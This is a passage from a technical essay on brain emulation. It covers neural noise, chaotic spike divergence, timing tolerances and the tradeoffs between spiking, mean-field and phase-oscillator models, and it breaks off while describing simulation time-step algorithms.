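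Some of this variability comes from the experiment, because an animal that moves its whiskers differently on each trial receives a different stimulus even if the procedure is the same. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the cortical layer where touch signals first arrive, in awake mice that touched an object with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within brief, millisecond-scale periods after a touch.

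The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would under random firing, and often as little as possible. Because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike, one that averages 0.6 spikes per touch varies least when it fires once on 60% of touches and not at all on the rest. Its variance is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whereas random (Poisson) firing would give 0.6. Much of the apparent noise in awake cortex may therefore be an accurate response to something nobody measured.

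### Where the variation comes from

Ion channels, the proteins that produce a neuron's electrical activity, open and close partly at random. Synapses are a larger source of noise. They often release no transmitter when a spike arrives, and sometimes release it without a spike. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite a release probability of about 50% in brain slices for synapses between large cortical neurons of one type, and an estimate of about 10% in the living brain.

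Large volleys partly overcome the unreliability of synaptic release. If 250 spikes arrive together and each has a 10% chance of causing release, the receiving neuron gets 25 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If only 25 spikes arrive, it gets 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is much larger relative to the mean.

Nolte and colleagues switched sources of noise on and off separately in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Nobody can do this in an animal. Random synaptic release alone made repeated runs diverge about as fast as all the noise sources together, while channel noise alone made them diverge much more slowly. The comparison may somewhat understate the effect of channel noise, because the model included it in only 1,137 neurons, and in long nerve fibres it might shift spikes by several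 milliseconds.

They estimate that any further source of noise would have to move the voltage at the cell body by about 1 mV to speed up the drift noticeably. If an emulation simulates the synaptic noise, random voltage errors well below 1 mV will therefore be barely noticeable. Where the voltage rises at 1 mV per millisecond, a 1 mV error shifts the spike by 1 ms.

The remaining source of variability, ongoing activity, is the hardest to classify. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) separate intrinsic noise, which carries no information, from the influence of other brain areas, which may carry information, for example about arousal. Both make responses to a repeated stimulus vary, so a builder who counts both as noise will overestimate the noise and allow too much error.

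Ongoing activity can also have an order that is hidden when spikes are timed against an external clock. Luczak (2007) describes simultaneous recordings of 50 to 200 neurons in anaesthetized and awake rats without any stimulus. Each time the local cortex switched from silence to activity, the neurons fired in a characteristic sequence, which was most precise in about the first 100 ms.

### One extra spike in a living cortex

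To put a lower limit on intrinsic noise, London and colleagues asked what happens if two trials differ by only one spike. The difference spreads if an extra spike causes more than one further spike on average, and dies out if it causes fewer.

They estimated the number from two quantities. One is how many neurons a cortical neuron contacts, which anatomists put at about 1,500. The other is the chance that a single input makes the receiving neuron fire a spike it would not otherwise have fired. To find it, they injected tiny pulses of current, comparable to synaptic inputs, into 40 neurons in the whisker area of anaesthetized rats, and scaled the results to the size of a typical synaptic input. The chance was 0.019, so the estimate is

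1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28 extra spikes,

with an uncertainty of 13 either way. Unchecked, five rounds of this would produce 28⁵, or about 17 million, extra spikes. In reality, extra excitation and extra inhibition increasingly cancel out, and the disturbance levels off.

A second experiment tested the prediction directly. The researchers triggered single spikes in ten neurons, one neuron at a time and 13,000 times in total, and recorded from neighbouring neurons. In the 10 to 20 ms after each spike, the neighbours' firing rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second per neuron. The theory had predicted a rise of 0.04 to 0.08.

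Disturbances of this kind happen constantly, and London and colleagues calculated that they cause a neuron's voltage to vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV without carrying information. By their criterion, a spike can be precise to 1 ms only if the voltage rises by twice that amount within 1 ms. In their recordings, such a jump occurred about once every 10,000 seconds (three hours) per neuron. Even jumps fast enough for a precision of 10 to 20 ms occurred less than once every 40 seconds.

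They inferred that the cortex probably uses a rate code. They argue that the large effect of each spike suggests individual spikes don't matter, since many different disturbances lead to similar later activity, and the added spike could not be identified downstream.

In a 2025 University of Cambridge exam, *Control & Computation in Living Systems*, engineering students had to judge whether this argument is sound. A good answer would start with what London and colleagues mean by "rate", which is an average over a large population of neurons. Such an average can change fast. Volgushev (2016) reviews experiments in which populations of cortical neurons changed their firing within 1 to 3 ms of a change in their input, and followed input frequencies of 300 Hz or more. A 40 Hz volley is a rise and fall in this kind of rate. The argument therefore counts against codes in which a particular neuron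 must fire at a particular millisecond, but it doesn't support an emulation that averages rates over 100 ms.

The evidence that large, fast voltage jumps are rare is also weaker than the evidence for amplification. The rats were under anaesthesia, which may suppress them, and the only stimulus during those recordings was a slowly turning drum of sandpaper. London and colleagues limit their conclusion to slow stimuli and higher-order processing, which probably includes conscious thought. They exempt rapid responses to fast-changing stimuli, such as those Hires and colleagues studied in awake mice.

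However, stimulating a single cell in the whisker area can influence what an awake rat does. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks*, describe this as highly surprising if only large averages count. In their simulations, the effect was detectable if the neurons reading out the activity weighted some cells slightly more than others, as they might after training.

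### One extra spike in a simulated one

Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, tested the same sensitivity in a simulation with a million neurons, almost half a billion synapses and connections between areas based on a human brain scan. They removed all noise, ran the model twice from the same state, and added one spike to the second run. After 400 ms, the total electrical activity of the two runs differed by one standard deviation on average, and the pattern of activity soon differed everywhere. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the spike's location and the type of neuron made no significant difference.

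Adding a single synaptic input, a smaller disturbance than a spike, took longer to have an effect and often had none. Small errors can die out if they don't push any neuron across its threshold, but in a brain they would rarely do so, because new disturbances never stop. Earlier in the same study, the modellers simulated one random release per synapse per second, which amounts to nearly 500,000 disturbances every millisecond.

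The divergence was faster in larger networks, and later work suggests that 400 ms is too long for a real cortex. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, point out that Izhikevich and Edelman gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real neuron has. Their model has 3.5 million neurons with realistic numbers of synapses, in 34 areas of one hemisphere, and adding one spike changed the spiking in every area in less than 50 ms. But the 50 ms figure is the time to the first changes, while the 400 ms figure is the time to a large difference in the total.

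Noise makes runs diverge even sooner. Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of their model and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs had passed half its eventual maximum, and after about 400 ms no trace of the common starting point remained. The team then made the model fully deterministic and gave every neuron a current pulse so weak that it shifted most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 ms. These runs took longer to diverge but ended up almost as far apart.

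### What another decimal place buys

This kind of sensitivity is the mark of chaos, in which small differences grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. If a timing error starts at *e* and grows tenfold in every interval *T*, it reaches 1 ms after

*t* = *T* × log₁₀(1 ms / *e*).

Each further decimal digit of accuracy therefore adds only one more interval *T*. Nobody has measured *T* for a human brain, so the values here are illustrative.

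| Initial timing error | Time to reach 1 ms if *T* = 20 ms | Time to reach 1 ms if *T* = 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 20 ms | 0.1 s |
| 0.001 ms | 60 ms | 0.3 s |
| A millionth of a millisecond | 120 ms | 0.6 s |
| A trillionth of a millisecond | 240 ms | 1.2 s |

To keep an emulation's spikes within 1 ms of the original's for one minute, a builder would need about 3,000 correct decimal places in the first case and 600 in the second, and no scanner will ever measure a neuron's voltage that precisely. The requirement is the same whether the error comes from a coarse time step, a rounded number or a slightly wrong measurement of the original brain.

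Even a perfect scan and perfect arithmetic would not keep an emulation's spikes aligned with the original brain's, because the scan does not contain the brain's random events. If someone could restart the original brain from the same state, the two runs would diverge as the runs of Nolte's model did. An emulation that diverges after a few tens of milliseconds is therefore doing only what the person's own brain would have done on a second run.

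An emulation, by contrast, can produce exactly the same spikes on every run if it uses the same random numbers. That doesn't show it is accurate, because a badly wrong emulation can be just as repeatable.

### Input that restores the timing

The mice's neurons responded to touch with a precision that is surprising if cortical activity is so chaotic. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (June 2026) describes this "variability paradox" and notes that pure chaos would prevent the cortex from representing a stimulus consistently.

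Nolte and colleagues reproduced both noise amplification and reliable spike timing in one model. They fed in spike trains that other researchers had recorded from the thalamus of rats during whisker movements, and repeated the run 30 times with different random noise. With this input, some neurons fired at almost the same times in every run. The thalamic input was too weak to simply overpower the rest, since it supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in layer 4 and less in the deeper layers. When the team cut the neurons off from one another's responses and left only the direct input, most of the reliability disappeared. The cortical network, which amplifies noise when it has no outside input, was therefore amplifying the shared thalamic signal.

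The model was still chaotic during the stimulus. When the researchers restarted it from one saved state in the middle of the stimulus, the two runs diverged as fast as before, but not as far, because the input kept driving both towards the same response.

These figures are an upper limit on reliability, because the thalamic spikes were identical in every run, whereas a real thalamus varies. The team's score treats each spike as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 ms and measures the overlap, so two spikes 3 ms apart still score 91%. "Millisecond precision" here therefore means that a spike recurs within a few milliseconds, as a high score can't distinguish a precision of 1 ms from one of 3 ms.

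Reliability also depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition, rising steeply as the model approached the setting that best matched recordings from living animals. Beyond that point, the whole network fired in all-or-nothing bursts. An emulation with slightly weak excitation could therefore be less precise than the brain even if its arithmetic is accurate, and a shorter time step would not fix this.

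The precision limit should come from periods of strong or shared input, when the brain's spike timing is most precise. If an emulation's spike timing were allowed to vary as much as the brain's does at rest, it would vary too much during a stimulus such as a touch on the hand.

### Matching statistics instead of spikes

An emulation cannot match a brain spike for spike for more than a fraction of a second, except in neurons whose spikes a strong stimulus keeps aligned. The theories require only tight clustering of spikes, a steady phase, or dependence between groups of neurons. These statistics can stay the same even when every individual spike time changes.

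In Nolte's model, spike times diverged between runs within tens of milliseconds, but most neurons' spike counts over a second varied much less than they would have if the neurons had fired randomly.

A fair test checks whether the emulation stays within the range of the brain's own variation. Suppose the spike times in a volley have a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.2 ms across repeated recordings of the same person doing the same task. An emulation with a standard deviation of 2.1 ms passes, even if none of its spikes matches a recorded spike, but one with 3 ms fails despite perfect firing rates. The builder can test phase locking between areas and correlations between neurons in the same way.

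The emulation's timing statistics must match the brain's in each situation separately. If a brain's volleys alternate between a spread of 1 ms and 3 ms, an emulation with a constant spread of 2 ms would match the average but lose any effects of the change. Matching only pairwise correlations can also miss structure that appears only in larger groups of neurons, as the exclusive-or example showed.

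A playback with the right statistics would also pass all these tests, so the builder should also add a spike and measure its effect. In an emulation of a rat's whisker cortex, one extra spike should lead to about 28 more, give or take 13, among the neurons contacted by the cell that fired it. If it leads to none, or to thousands, the emulation is not working as the brain does, even if its spontaneous activity looks right.

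### The tolerance as a range

Even the brain's most precise spike timing has a measured variation of about 1 to 2 ms. The limit this sets for an emulation depends on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Tolerance | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent for each spike, on top of simulated biological noise | 0.5 to 1 ms (standard deviation) | Total scatter may exceed the brain's by 10% |
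| Random and independent for each spike, in place of biological noise | 1 to 2 ms (standard deviation) | The errors resemble the noise they replace |
| Fixed error in the delay between two groups | Up to about 1 ms | A phase error of 14 degrees at 40 Hz, or 26 degrees at 73.5 Hz, is acceptable |
| The same delay for every spike | No limit from synchrony | Input and output shift by the same amount |

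The second row is riskier than it looks because biological noise can sustain activity as well as blur spike times. In Izhikevich and Edelman's model, activity initially died out unless synapses sometimes released transmitter at random. The network could stay active without this random release only after half an hour of simulated learning. Computing errors are unlikely to sustain activity in the same way. The third row depends on how much phase error the emulated circuits can tolerate, not on the brain's variability, because random scatter doesn't justify allowing a fixed error.

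This fits the earlier jitter simulations, in which synchrony within about 4 ms affected firing and errors of 1 or 2 ms would have done little harm. But the figure of 1 to 2 ms comes mostly from slices of rat cortex with synapses blocked, and nobody has measured how much of the scatter within a volley is independent in human cortex.

If London and colleagues are right about higher-order processing, spike times there may vary by 10 ms or more, and a builder might want to relax the precision limit to match. That would be safe only if the variation is independent from neuron to neuron. Independent scatter of 10 ms would reduce a 40 Hz rhythm to about 4% of its strength, so wherever the brain has a strong gamma rhythm, the neurons producing it must be more precise than that or vary together. In areas without such a rhythm, a tolerance of several milliseconds may be enough.

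## Choosing between spiking, mean-field and rate models

A strong gamma rhythm doesn't require any neuron to fire on every cycle. *What Determines the Frequency of Fast Network Oscillations With Irregular Neural Discharges?* (Brunel and Wang, 2003) describes slices of brain tissue in which the local field oscillates 30 to 40 times a second while each pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type) fires irregularly about twice a second, or once every 15 to 20 cycles. The rhythm is a property of the group, so a model of the group might reproduce it without simulating any spikes.

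### A rhythm from neurons that rarely fire

Brunel and Wang reproduced this behaviour with integrate-and-fire neurons, typically 4,000 pyramidal cells and 1,000 inhibitory ones. The population oscillated at 40 Hz, while pyramidal cells averaged 2 spikes per second and inhibitory cells 10. Each neuron's average input was too weak to make it fire, so it spiked only when random fluctuations pushed it over threshold. When inhibition is low across the network, every neuron is more likely to fire, although few do. Those few spikes raise the inhibition again, which makes every neuron less likely to fire.

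With 4,000 pyramidal cells firing twice a second, each 25 ms cycle contains about 200 spikes, enough for a clear rhythm. But any two cells would fire in the same millisecond by chance only 2 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.004 times a second, or once in 250 seconds. If the probability of firing follows a sine wave between zero and twice its average, their spikes would coincide once in 167 seconds. Even if every spike fell within the same quarter of the cycle, they would coincide only about once a minute.

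*Sparsely synchronized neuronal oscillations* (Brunel and Hakim, 2008) contrasts this sparse synchrony with an older picture in which neurons fire like clocks, at or near the frequency of the rhythm. Noise and differences between neurons easily disrupt clock-like synchrony. In the gamma recordings the paper surveys, pyramidal cells fire far below the frequency of the rhythm, both in slices and in living animals. The evidence on inhibitory cells is mixed. One slice study found two types that fired about once per cycle, while two other studies found sparse firing.

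*Inferring collective synchrony observing spiking of one or several neurons* (Pikovsky and Rosenblum, 2025) distinguishes two forms of sparse synchrony. In the strong form, a neuron skips cycles but fires at about the same phase when it fires. In the weak form, the rhythm only changes the neuron's probability of firing. In one simulation of the strong form, the gaps between a neuron's spikes were close to 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3 periods of the rhythm, whereas in the weak form the gaps could take any value. The standard measure of gap irregularity barely changed as synchrony appeared, so an emulation could match a brain's firing rates and irregularity and still have the wrong amount of synchrony.

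Their remedy needs only a few neurons, or even one. It measures the time differences between all pairs of spikes, not just successive ones, and checks whether some differences remain more common than others at long intervals. That would help a builder who has recordings from only a few cells of the original brain. But the method needs a long recording of a fairly regular rhythm, and real gamma tends to come in short bursts.

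Sparse synchrony can satisfy the looser proposals of Crick and Koch (1990) and of Llinás, but a broad sparse rhythm does not meet the millisecond precision that Engel and Singer require, even in a living brain. Anyone who holds their stricter view has to show that the brain also produces much more tightly synchronized volleys of spikes.

### Wilson and Cowan's rate equations

In 1972 Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan described a patch of cortex with two quantities, the activity of its excitatory neurons (*E*) and of its inhibitory neurons (*I*). *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* sets out the equations. With simpler letters and a separate time constant for each group, they are

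τ_E d*E*/d*t* = −*E* + (1 − *kE*) *f*(*aE* − *bI* + *h*)

τ_I d*I*/d*t* = −*I* + (1 − *kI*) *g*(*cE* − *dI* + *q*).

The functions *f* and *g* convert input into activity, *a* to *d* are connection strengths, and *h* and *q* are outside inputs. The factors containing *k* account for neurons that have just fired and can't yet fire again. Without input, activity fades at a speed set by the time constants, τ_E and τ_I.

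The rhythm comes from the loop of excitation and inhibition described earlier, in which *a* builds up excitation, *c* passes it to the inhibitory neurons, and *b* lets them suppress it. *Top-Down Influences on Local Networks* reports that these oscillations die out when self-excitation is weak and continue when it is strong. Sustained oscillation is also more likely when inhibition is slower than excitation.

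A simple case shows why. Ignore the *k* terms, and let *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* be the connection strengths multiplied by the slopes of *f* and *g* at the steady state. A small disturbance grows into an oscillation if

(*A* − 1)/τ_E > (1 + *D*)/τ_I,

provided that the loop through inhibition, *BC*, is strong enough to bring excitation back down. If τ_E is 5 ms, τ_I is 10 ms and *D* is zero, *A* must exceed 1.5. When *BC* is about 3.7, the rhythm starts at 40 Hz. With time constants of 100 and 200 ms, the same strengths give 2 Hz. So a rate-coded emulation can produce a gamma rhythm from its own dynamics if its rates change fast enough.

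The Wilson–Cowan equations omit correlations by design, to remain tractable, and *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations* (2019) acknowledges that they are not generally accurate quantitatively. One consequence, identified in *Generalized activity equations for spiking neural network dynamics* (2013), is that the equations give a population a fixed gain (the amount by which its output changes with its input). This is a valid approximation if neurons fire asynchronously, but correlated firing can change the gain, as in the extreme example of the neuron with 100 inputs described earlier. The 2013 paper derives extended equations that track correlations as well as average activity, so not all rate models omit them.

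### The rhythm that standard rate equations miss

Networks of inhibitory neurons can also generate gamma oscillations without excitatory neurons. Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017), in *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, simulated 1,000 inhibitory neurons in some biophysical detail. When each spike's synaptic effect decayed over 5 ms, the network oscillated in the gamma band. When it decayed over 50 ms, the oscillation disappeared.

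The Wilson–Cowan description of the same kind of network is

τ_m d*R*/d*t* = −*R* + Φ(Θ − *J*τ_m*S*)

τ_d d*S*/d*t* = −*S* + *R*,

where *R* is the firing rate, *S* the synaptic activation, Φ the response curve, Θ the outside input and *J* the strength of inhibition. τ_m and τ_d are the time constants of the neurons and synapses. These equations can't sustain an oscillation at any setting. Inhibition keeps a rhythm going only if it takes effect about half a cycle after the activity that caused it. Here the neurons and the synapses each contribute a lag of less than a quarter of a cycle, so the total always falls short.

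Spiking neurons also lag because their voltage takes time to climb to the threshold and drops back after each spike. Devalle and colleagues captured this with equations that follow the population's mean voltage as well as its firing rate. With their settings for 5 ms synapses, these equations and the standard rate equations have the same steady rate, about 18 spikes per second. After a small disturbance, the standard equations return to that rate, with each cycle of the disturbance less than 5% as large as the one before. In the equations with voltage, the disturbance starts to oscillate at about 36 Hz and at first grows 1.8-fold per cycle. A builder who compared only the models' steady rates would miss this difference.

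Modellers often repair the standard equations by adding a fixed delay. In Brunel and Hakim's example, with a 10 ms time constant and a 2 ms delay, strong inhibition produces a sustained rhythm with a period of 7.3 ms. The repair is useful, but the period is always two to four times the delay, so the modeller largely sets the frequency by choosing the delay. If stimulation or a drug changed how quickly real neurons reach their threshold, the added delay would stay the same.

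Devalle and colleagues also found that the standard equations are adequate when synapses are slow and outside input changes slowly, because the two descriptions then become equivalent. They differ again when the input varies about as fast as a neuron's voltage can respond, because fast input makes some neurons fire together even when the synapses are slow. A rate model that works well for a person at rest could therefore fail when the person sees a sudden movement or hears a sudden noise.

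### An exact mean-field model

In *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015) derived the equations with voltage from spiking neurons in four steps, rather than guessing the equations' form.

1. **Choose the neuron.** Each voltage obeys d*V*/d*t* = *V*² + input. Once *V* is high enough, it shoots up to infinity in a finite time. That counts as a spike, and *V* restarts from minus infinity. This is the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron.
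2. **Replace neurons with a density.** With infinitely many neurons, the model can follow what fraction of them has each voltage. The total is constant, so the density changes only as neurons move along the voltage axis.
3. **Fix the shape.** Among neurons with the same background input, the voltages follow a Lorentzian curve, a bell-like curve with heavy tails. It shifts and widens but keeps its form. Far out in the tail, the density is the half-width divided by π*V*², and neurons move at speed *V*². Multiplying the two gives the firing rate, which is the half-width divided by π.
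4. **Average over the neurons.** If the background inputs also follow a Lorentzian curve, with centre η and half-width Δ, the average over all neurons reduces to the solution at a single complex value of the input.

Two equations remain, for the firing rate *r* and the mean voltage *v*:

d*r*/d*t* = Δ/π + 2*rv*

d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + η + *Jr* + *I*(*t*) − π²*r*².

Here *J* is the strength of the coupling, positive for excitation, and *I*(*t*) is outside input shared by all the neurons. Time is in units of the membrane time constant. When the mean voltage is positive, the term 2*rv* makes the rate rise steeply. The last term then pulls the voltage down, because neurons reset after they fire.

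Montbrió and colleagues studied a case with *J* = 15, η = −5 and Δ = 1. Without outside input, the two equations have two stable states. If the membrane time constant is 10 ms, the population fires at about 8 spikes per second in the quiet state and 103 in the active one. After a small disturbance, the active state oscillates at 53 Hz, with each cycle about 56% as large as the last. If the rate initially swings 50% above and below its steady value, coincident spikes are roughly 12% more common than chance, but only about 1% more common two cycles later. The equations therefore reproduce a short burst of gamma synchrony, which in the spiking network comes from a fraction of the neurons briefly firing together.

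The same two variables also give a degree of synchrony. Place each neuron on a circle according to how far it has progressed towards its next spike, draw an arrow from the centre to each neuron, and average the arrows. The length of the average, called the Kuramoto order parameter, is 0 if the arrows cancel and 1 if all the neurons are at the same point. Montbrió and colleagues showed that the average is

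*Z* = (1 − *W*\*)/(1 + *W*\*), with *W* = π*r* + *iv*,

where *W*\* is *W* with the sign of *v* reversed. The length of *Z* is then

|*Z*| = √{[(1 − π*r*)² + *v*²] / [(1 + π*r*)² + *v*²]}.

|*Z*| is 0.90 in the quiet state (*v* = −1.96) and 0.53 in the active state (*v* = −0.15), but the firing rate *r* is constant in both, so spikes coincide no more often than chance in either. |*Z*| is higher in the quiet state because most neurons sit near the same resting voltage, and it would be 1 in a completely silent population. An assessor who used |*Z*| to measure spike synchrony would therefore wrongly rank the quiet state as more synchronous. The better measure is how strongly *r* rises and falls over time.

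The model is exact only for the network in its derivation, in which infinitely many neurons all connect to one another and receive fixed inputs with a Lorentzian spread. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* stresses this limit and adds that model neurons with an exponential rather than a quadratic threshold can better match how real spikes begin. It therefore treats the model as one option among several. Some departures from the derivation's assumptions make little difference. Montbrió and colleagues found very similar behaviour with uniform and Gaussian inputs, and qualitative agreement when they replaced the fixed differences between neurons with random noise.

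Other departures affect whether a rhythm exists. In the inhibitory model, Devalle and colleagues calculated that gamma disappears once the half-width of the inputs exceeds 14.5% of their central value. In their more detailed neurons, a spread of about 6% was enough to abolish it, though the two figures measure spread differently. The rhythm in their model is also clock-like, with most neurons able to fire steadily by themselves, so the exact equations don't automatically describe the sparse synchrony that recordings of pyramidal cells suggest.

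Recent work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Low dimensional dynamics of a sparse balanced synaptic network* (2025) covers networks in which neurons have few connections, and *Low Dimensional Dynamics of Globally Coupled Complex Riccati Equations* (2025) covers populations that contain clusters. *Macroscopic dynamics of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons subject to correlated noise* (2026) covers noise that is correlated over time, and *Two-phase quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons* (2026) gives an exact description of neurons whose voltages stay finite.

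*Multi-stable oscillations in cortical networks with two classes of inhibition* (2025) adds a second type of inhibitory neuron. In its mean-field model, a constant state corresponds to asynchronous spiking and a repeating cycle to a synchronous rhythm. At some settings two rhythms are possible, and the network's starting state can determine which one occurs. A builder who tests such an emulation from only one starting state could miss a rhythm that the original brain uses.

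Small groups of neurons need separate treatment because their activity fluctuates more relative to its average. The 200 spikes per cycle from 4,000 pyramidal cells vary by about 14, or 7%, if the cells fire independently around the rhythm. A group of 100 such cells produces 5 spikes per cycle, give or take 2.2, so a smooth curve describes its activity poorly. Noise can also sustain a rhythm that would otherwise die out. Wallace, Benayoun and colleagues call such rhythms quasi-cycles in *Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons* (2011), and found that they can produce population gamma while single neurons fire much more slowly. A mean-field model without noise would settle into silence or steady firing, so the builder has to add fluctuations of the right size.

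### Gamma synchronization from phase alone

A still simpler model drops the firing rate and keeps only the phase of each group's rhythm. Lowet, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1*, tested one on recordings from the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. Gamma is faster where the image has higher contrast, so a grating with uneven contrast made sites 1 to 6 mm apart oscillate at different frequencies. The model describes the phase difference θ between two sites with a single equation:

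dθ/d*t* = Δω + ε*G*(θ) + noise.

Δω is the difference between the frequencies the two sites would have if they didn't interact, and ε is how strongly they pull on each other. *G* gives the direction and relative size of the pull at each phase difference, and was close to a sine wave. Without noise, the sites lock together if ε is at least as large as Δω. Otherwise the phase difference keeps drifting, but more slowly near a preferred value.

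One pair of sites differed in frequency by 2.8 Hz on average, with a pull of 1.8 Hz. Their phase difference therefore drifted at about 1 Hz near the preferred phase and 4.6 Hz at the opposite phase. The pair spent more time near the preferred phase, which gave a phase-locking value of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more distant pair differed by 5 Hz, with a pull of about 1 Hz, and had a phase-locking value of only 0.11.

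The results from the monkeys partly answer Ahmed and Cash's objection that gamma can't link parts of an object if its frequency differs across the visual cortex, because two sites can repeatedly return to the same phase relation without sharing a frequency. But a value of 0.11 is weak evidence of a link, and a neuron that had to detect the relation within a cycle or two would often detect the wrong phase.

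Lowet and colleagues estimated the equation's terms from the recordings and used them to predict phase locking and preferred phase. When they averaged pairs with similar distances and frequency differences, the equation explained 83% and 86% of the variation in phase locking in the two monkeys, and 92% and 88% of the variation in preferred phase. For individual pairs, it explained only 18% and 32% of the variation in phase locking. This is impressive for one equation, but they estimated its terms and tested it on the same recordings. The main analysis also covered only one visual area, so applying the equation to coherence between distant areas is an extrapolation.

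Coupled oscillators are less suitable as models of single neurons. *Effect of Inter-Modular Connection on Fast Sparse Synchronization* (2015) points out that they can describe full synchrony but not sparse synchrony, in which cells fire randomly and at low rates. This limitation doesn't apply to Lowet's model, because each of its oscillators represents a population.

### What each model keeps

The theories and experiments discussed so far give five properties to check. Volley width is how tightly a group's spikes cluster within a cycle, and joint variability is how the activity of different neurons or groups varies together. Neural complexity depends on joint variability.

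| Model | Population phase | Coherence between areas | Volley width | Which cells take part | Joint variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | Yes | Yes, with correct delays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact mean-field | Yes | Yes, with delays between groups | Yes, as the width of each peak in *r* | No | Between groups, if the builder adds realistic noise |
| Fast Wilson–Cowan | Yes for excitatory–inhibitory loops; purely inhibitory ones need an added delay | Yes, with the same limit | Roughly | No | Between groups, but without the effect of correlations on gain |
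| Phase oscillators | Yes | Yes | No | No | In phase only |
| Rates averaged over 100 ms | No | No | No | No | Slow changes only |
| Event-abstracted | No | No | No | Yes | Patterns of events, without their timing |

Every "yes" assumes that the model's parameters are correct. A spiking emulation with poorly measured delays could reproduce coherence between areas less accurately than a mean-field model fitted to recordings of the rhythm.

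The exact mean-field model comes close to the model suggested earlier for the dynamic core, in which each group has one variable for its firing rate and another for how its spikes cluster. It passes the rise and fall of the firing rate *r* to the next group, so that group can respond differently to volleys and to steady input with the same average. An explicit gate could then choose between groups, as described in the discussion of routing. But the model can't treat two neurons in the same group differently. If the neurons for "red" and "green" belong to one group, no rhythm in that group can bind red to the circle and green to the square.

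That limit also makes mean-field models a poor choice for copying a particular person. Much of what a person has learned probably depends on which neurons connect to which, and averaging over a group erases those details even if it preserves every rhythm. A spiking model is safer for that purpose. The loss of individual memories matters less when judging whether an existing mean-field emulation might be conscious, and the table gives no reason to dismiss that possibility under the dynamic core hypothesis or the looser versions of the 40 Hz proposals.

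### Synchrony as a variable

Whether a rate-coded emulation has synchrony depends partly on which firing rate is used to calculate how many coincident spikes to expect by chance. A population whose activity peaks 40 times a second is synchronous if that rate is the average over a second, but not if it is the momentary rate, *r*, because the extra coincidences are then already included in the number expected by chance.

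Brunel and Wang's synchrony index measures how much more often two randomly chosen neurons fire in the same millisecond than they would if they fired independently at their long-run average rates. For a large population, the index can be calculated from the population rate alone, as its variance over time divided by the square of its mean. A rate that follows a sine wave between zero and twice its mean has an index of 0.5, whether it comes from counting spikes or from solving the two equations of a mean-field model. By this measure, a mean-field emulation can have exactly as much synchrony as the spiking network it replaces.

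Someone who thinks consciousness consists partly in spikes coinciding may not accept that a mean-field emulation is enough. When many separate cells would fire at once in the brain, the emulation only increases one number. That number can be perfectly accurate without any spikes coinciding in the emulation.

A spiking emulation has a separate state for each neuron, and many of those states change at the same simulated moment. Although it contains only numbers, as the mean-field model does, it preserves the relation of many things happening together, which the mean-field model replaces with a total. A defender of the constitutive claim can therefore consistently accept the spiking emulation and reject the mean-field one, but only by specifying that the relation must hold between individual cells. Llinás's proposal, which concerns the phase of large loops, doesn't obviously require this.

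A builder could also make the mean-field emulation draw random spike times for each neuron from *r* and store them without using them. Those spikes would coincide as often as the ones in a sparsely synchronous network, but nothing else in the emulation would depend on them. If the stored spikes make the emulation conscious, then consciousness can depend on a list that has no effect on anything the emulation does or reports. If they don't, coincidence alone isn't enough, and the spikes must also affect other neurons. The defender then has to explain why the same effects wouldn't be enough when *r* produces them.

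## Setting the time step and the delivery of spikes

The equations of a spiking emulation describe voltages that change continuously, but a program calculates them only at certain moments, which the builder must choose. A poor choice can create synchrony that the original brain lacked, or destroy synchrony that it had, even if every neuron and synapse in the model is correct.

### Three ways to advance a network

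Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, describe two families of algorithm. In a fixed-step or "clock-driven" simulation, the program updates every neuron at each tick of a clock:

1. Advance every voltage by one step, *h*, including the effect of any spikes due to arrive.
2. If a voltage has reached threshold, record a spike at the end of the step and reset the neuron.
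3. Put the spike in a buffer for each target neuron, in the slot for the step when it should arrive.

An event-driven simulation jumps from one event to the next:

1. Take the earliest event from a queue. It is either a spike arriving at a neuron or a neuron reaching its threshold.
2. Calculate the neuron's state at exactly that moment.
3. If the neuron fires, add the spike's arrival at each target to the queue.
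4. Predict again when each affected neuron will fire, since new input can advance, postpone or cancel a spike.

An event-driven simulation doesn't have to place spikes on a time grid, but it needs a formula for a neuron's state at any future moment. Such formulas exist for simple integrate-and-fire neurons but not for Hodgkin–Huxley ones. Event-driven simulation also loses much of its speed advantage in a densely connected network. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average, so it needs updating about as often as in a fixed-step simulation with 0.1 ms steps.

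Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, combined the two approaches in a hybrid:

1. Choose a step no longer than the shortest delay in the network, so that no spike can arrive during the step in which a neuron sends it.
2. Within each step, advance each neuron from one incoming spike to the next, at their exact times.
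3. If the voltage crosses the threshold, estimate when it did so and reset the neuron from that moment.
4. Send the spike with two numbers, its step and its offset within the step.

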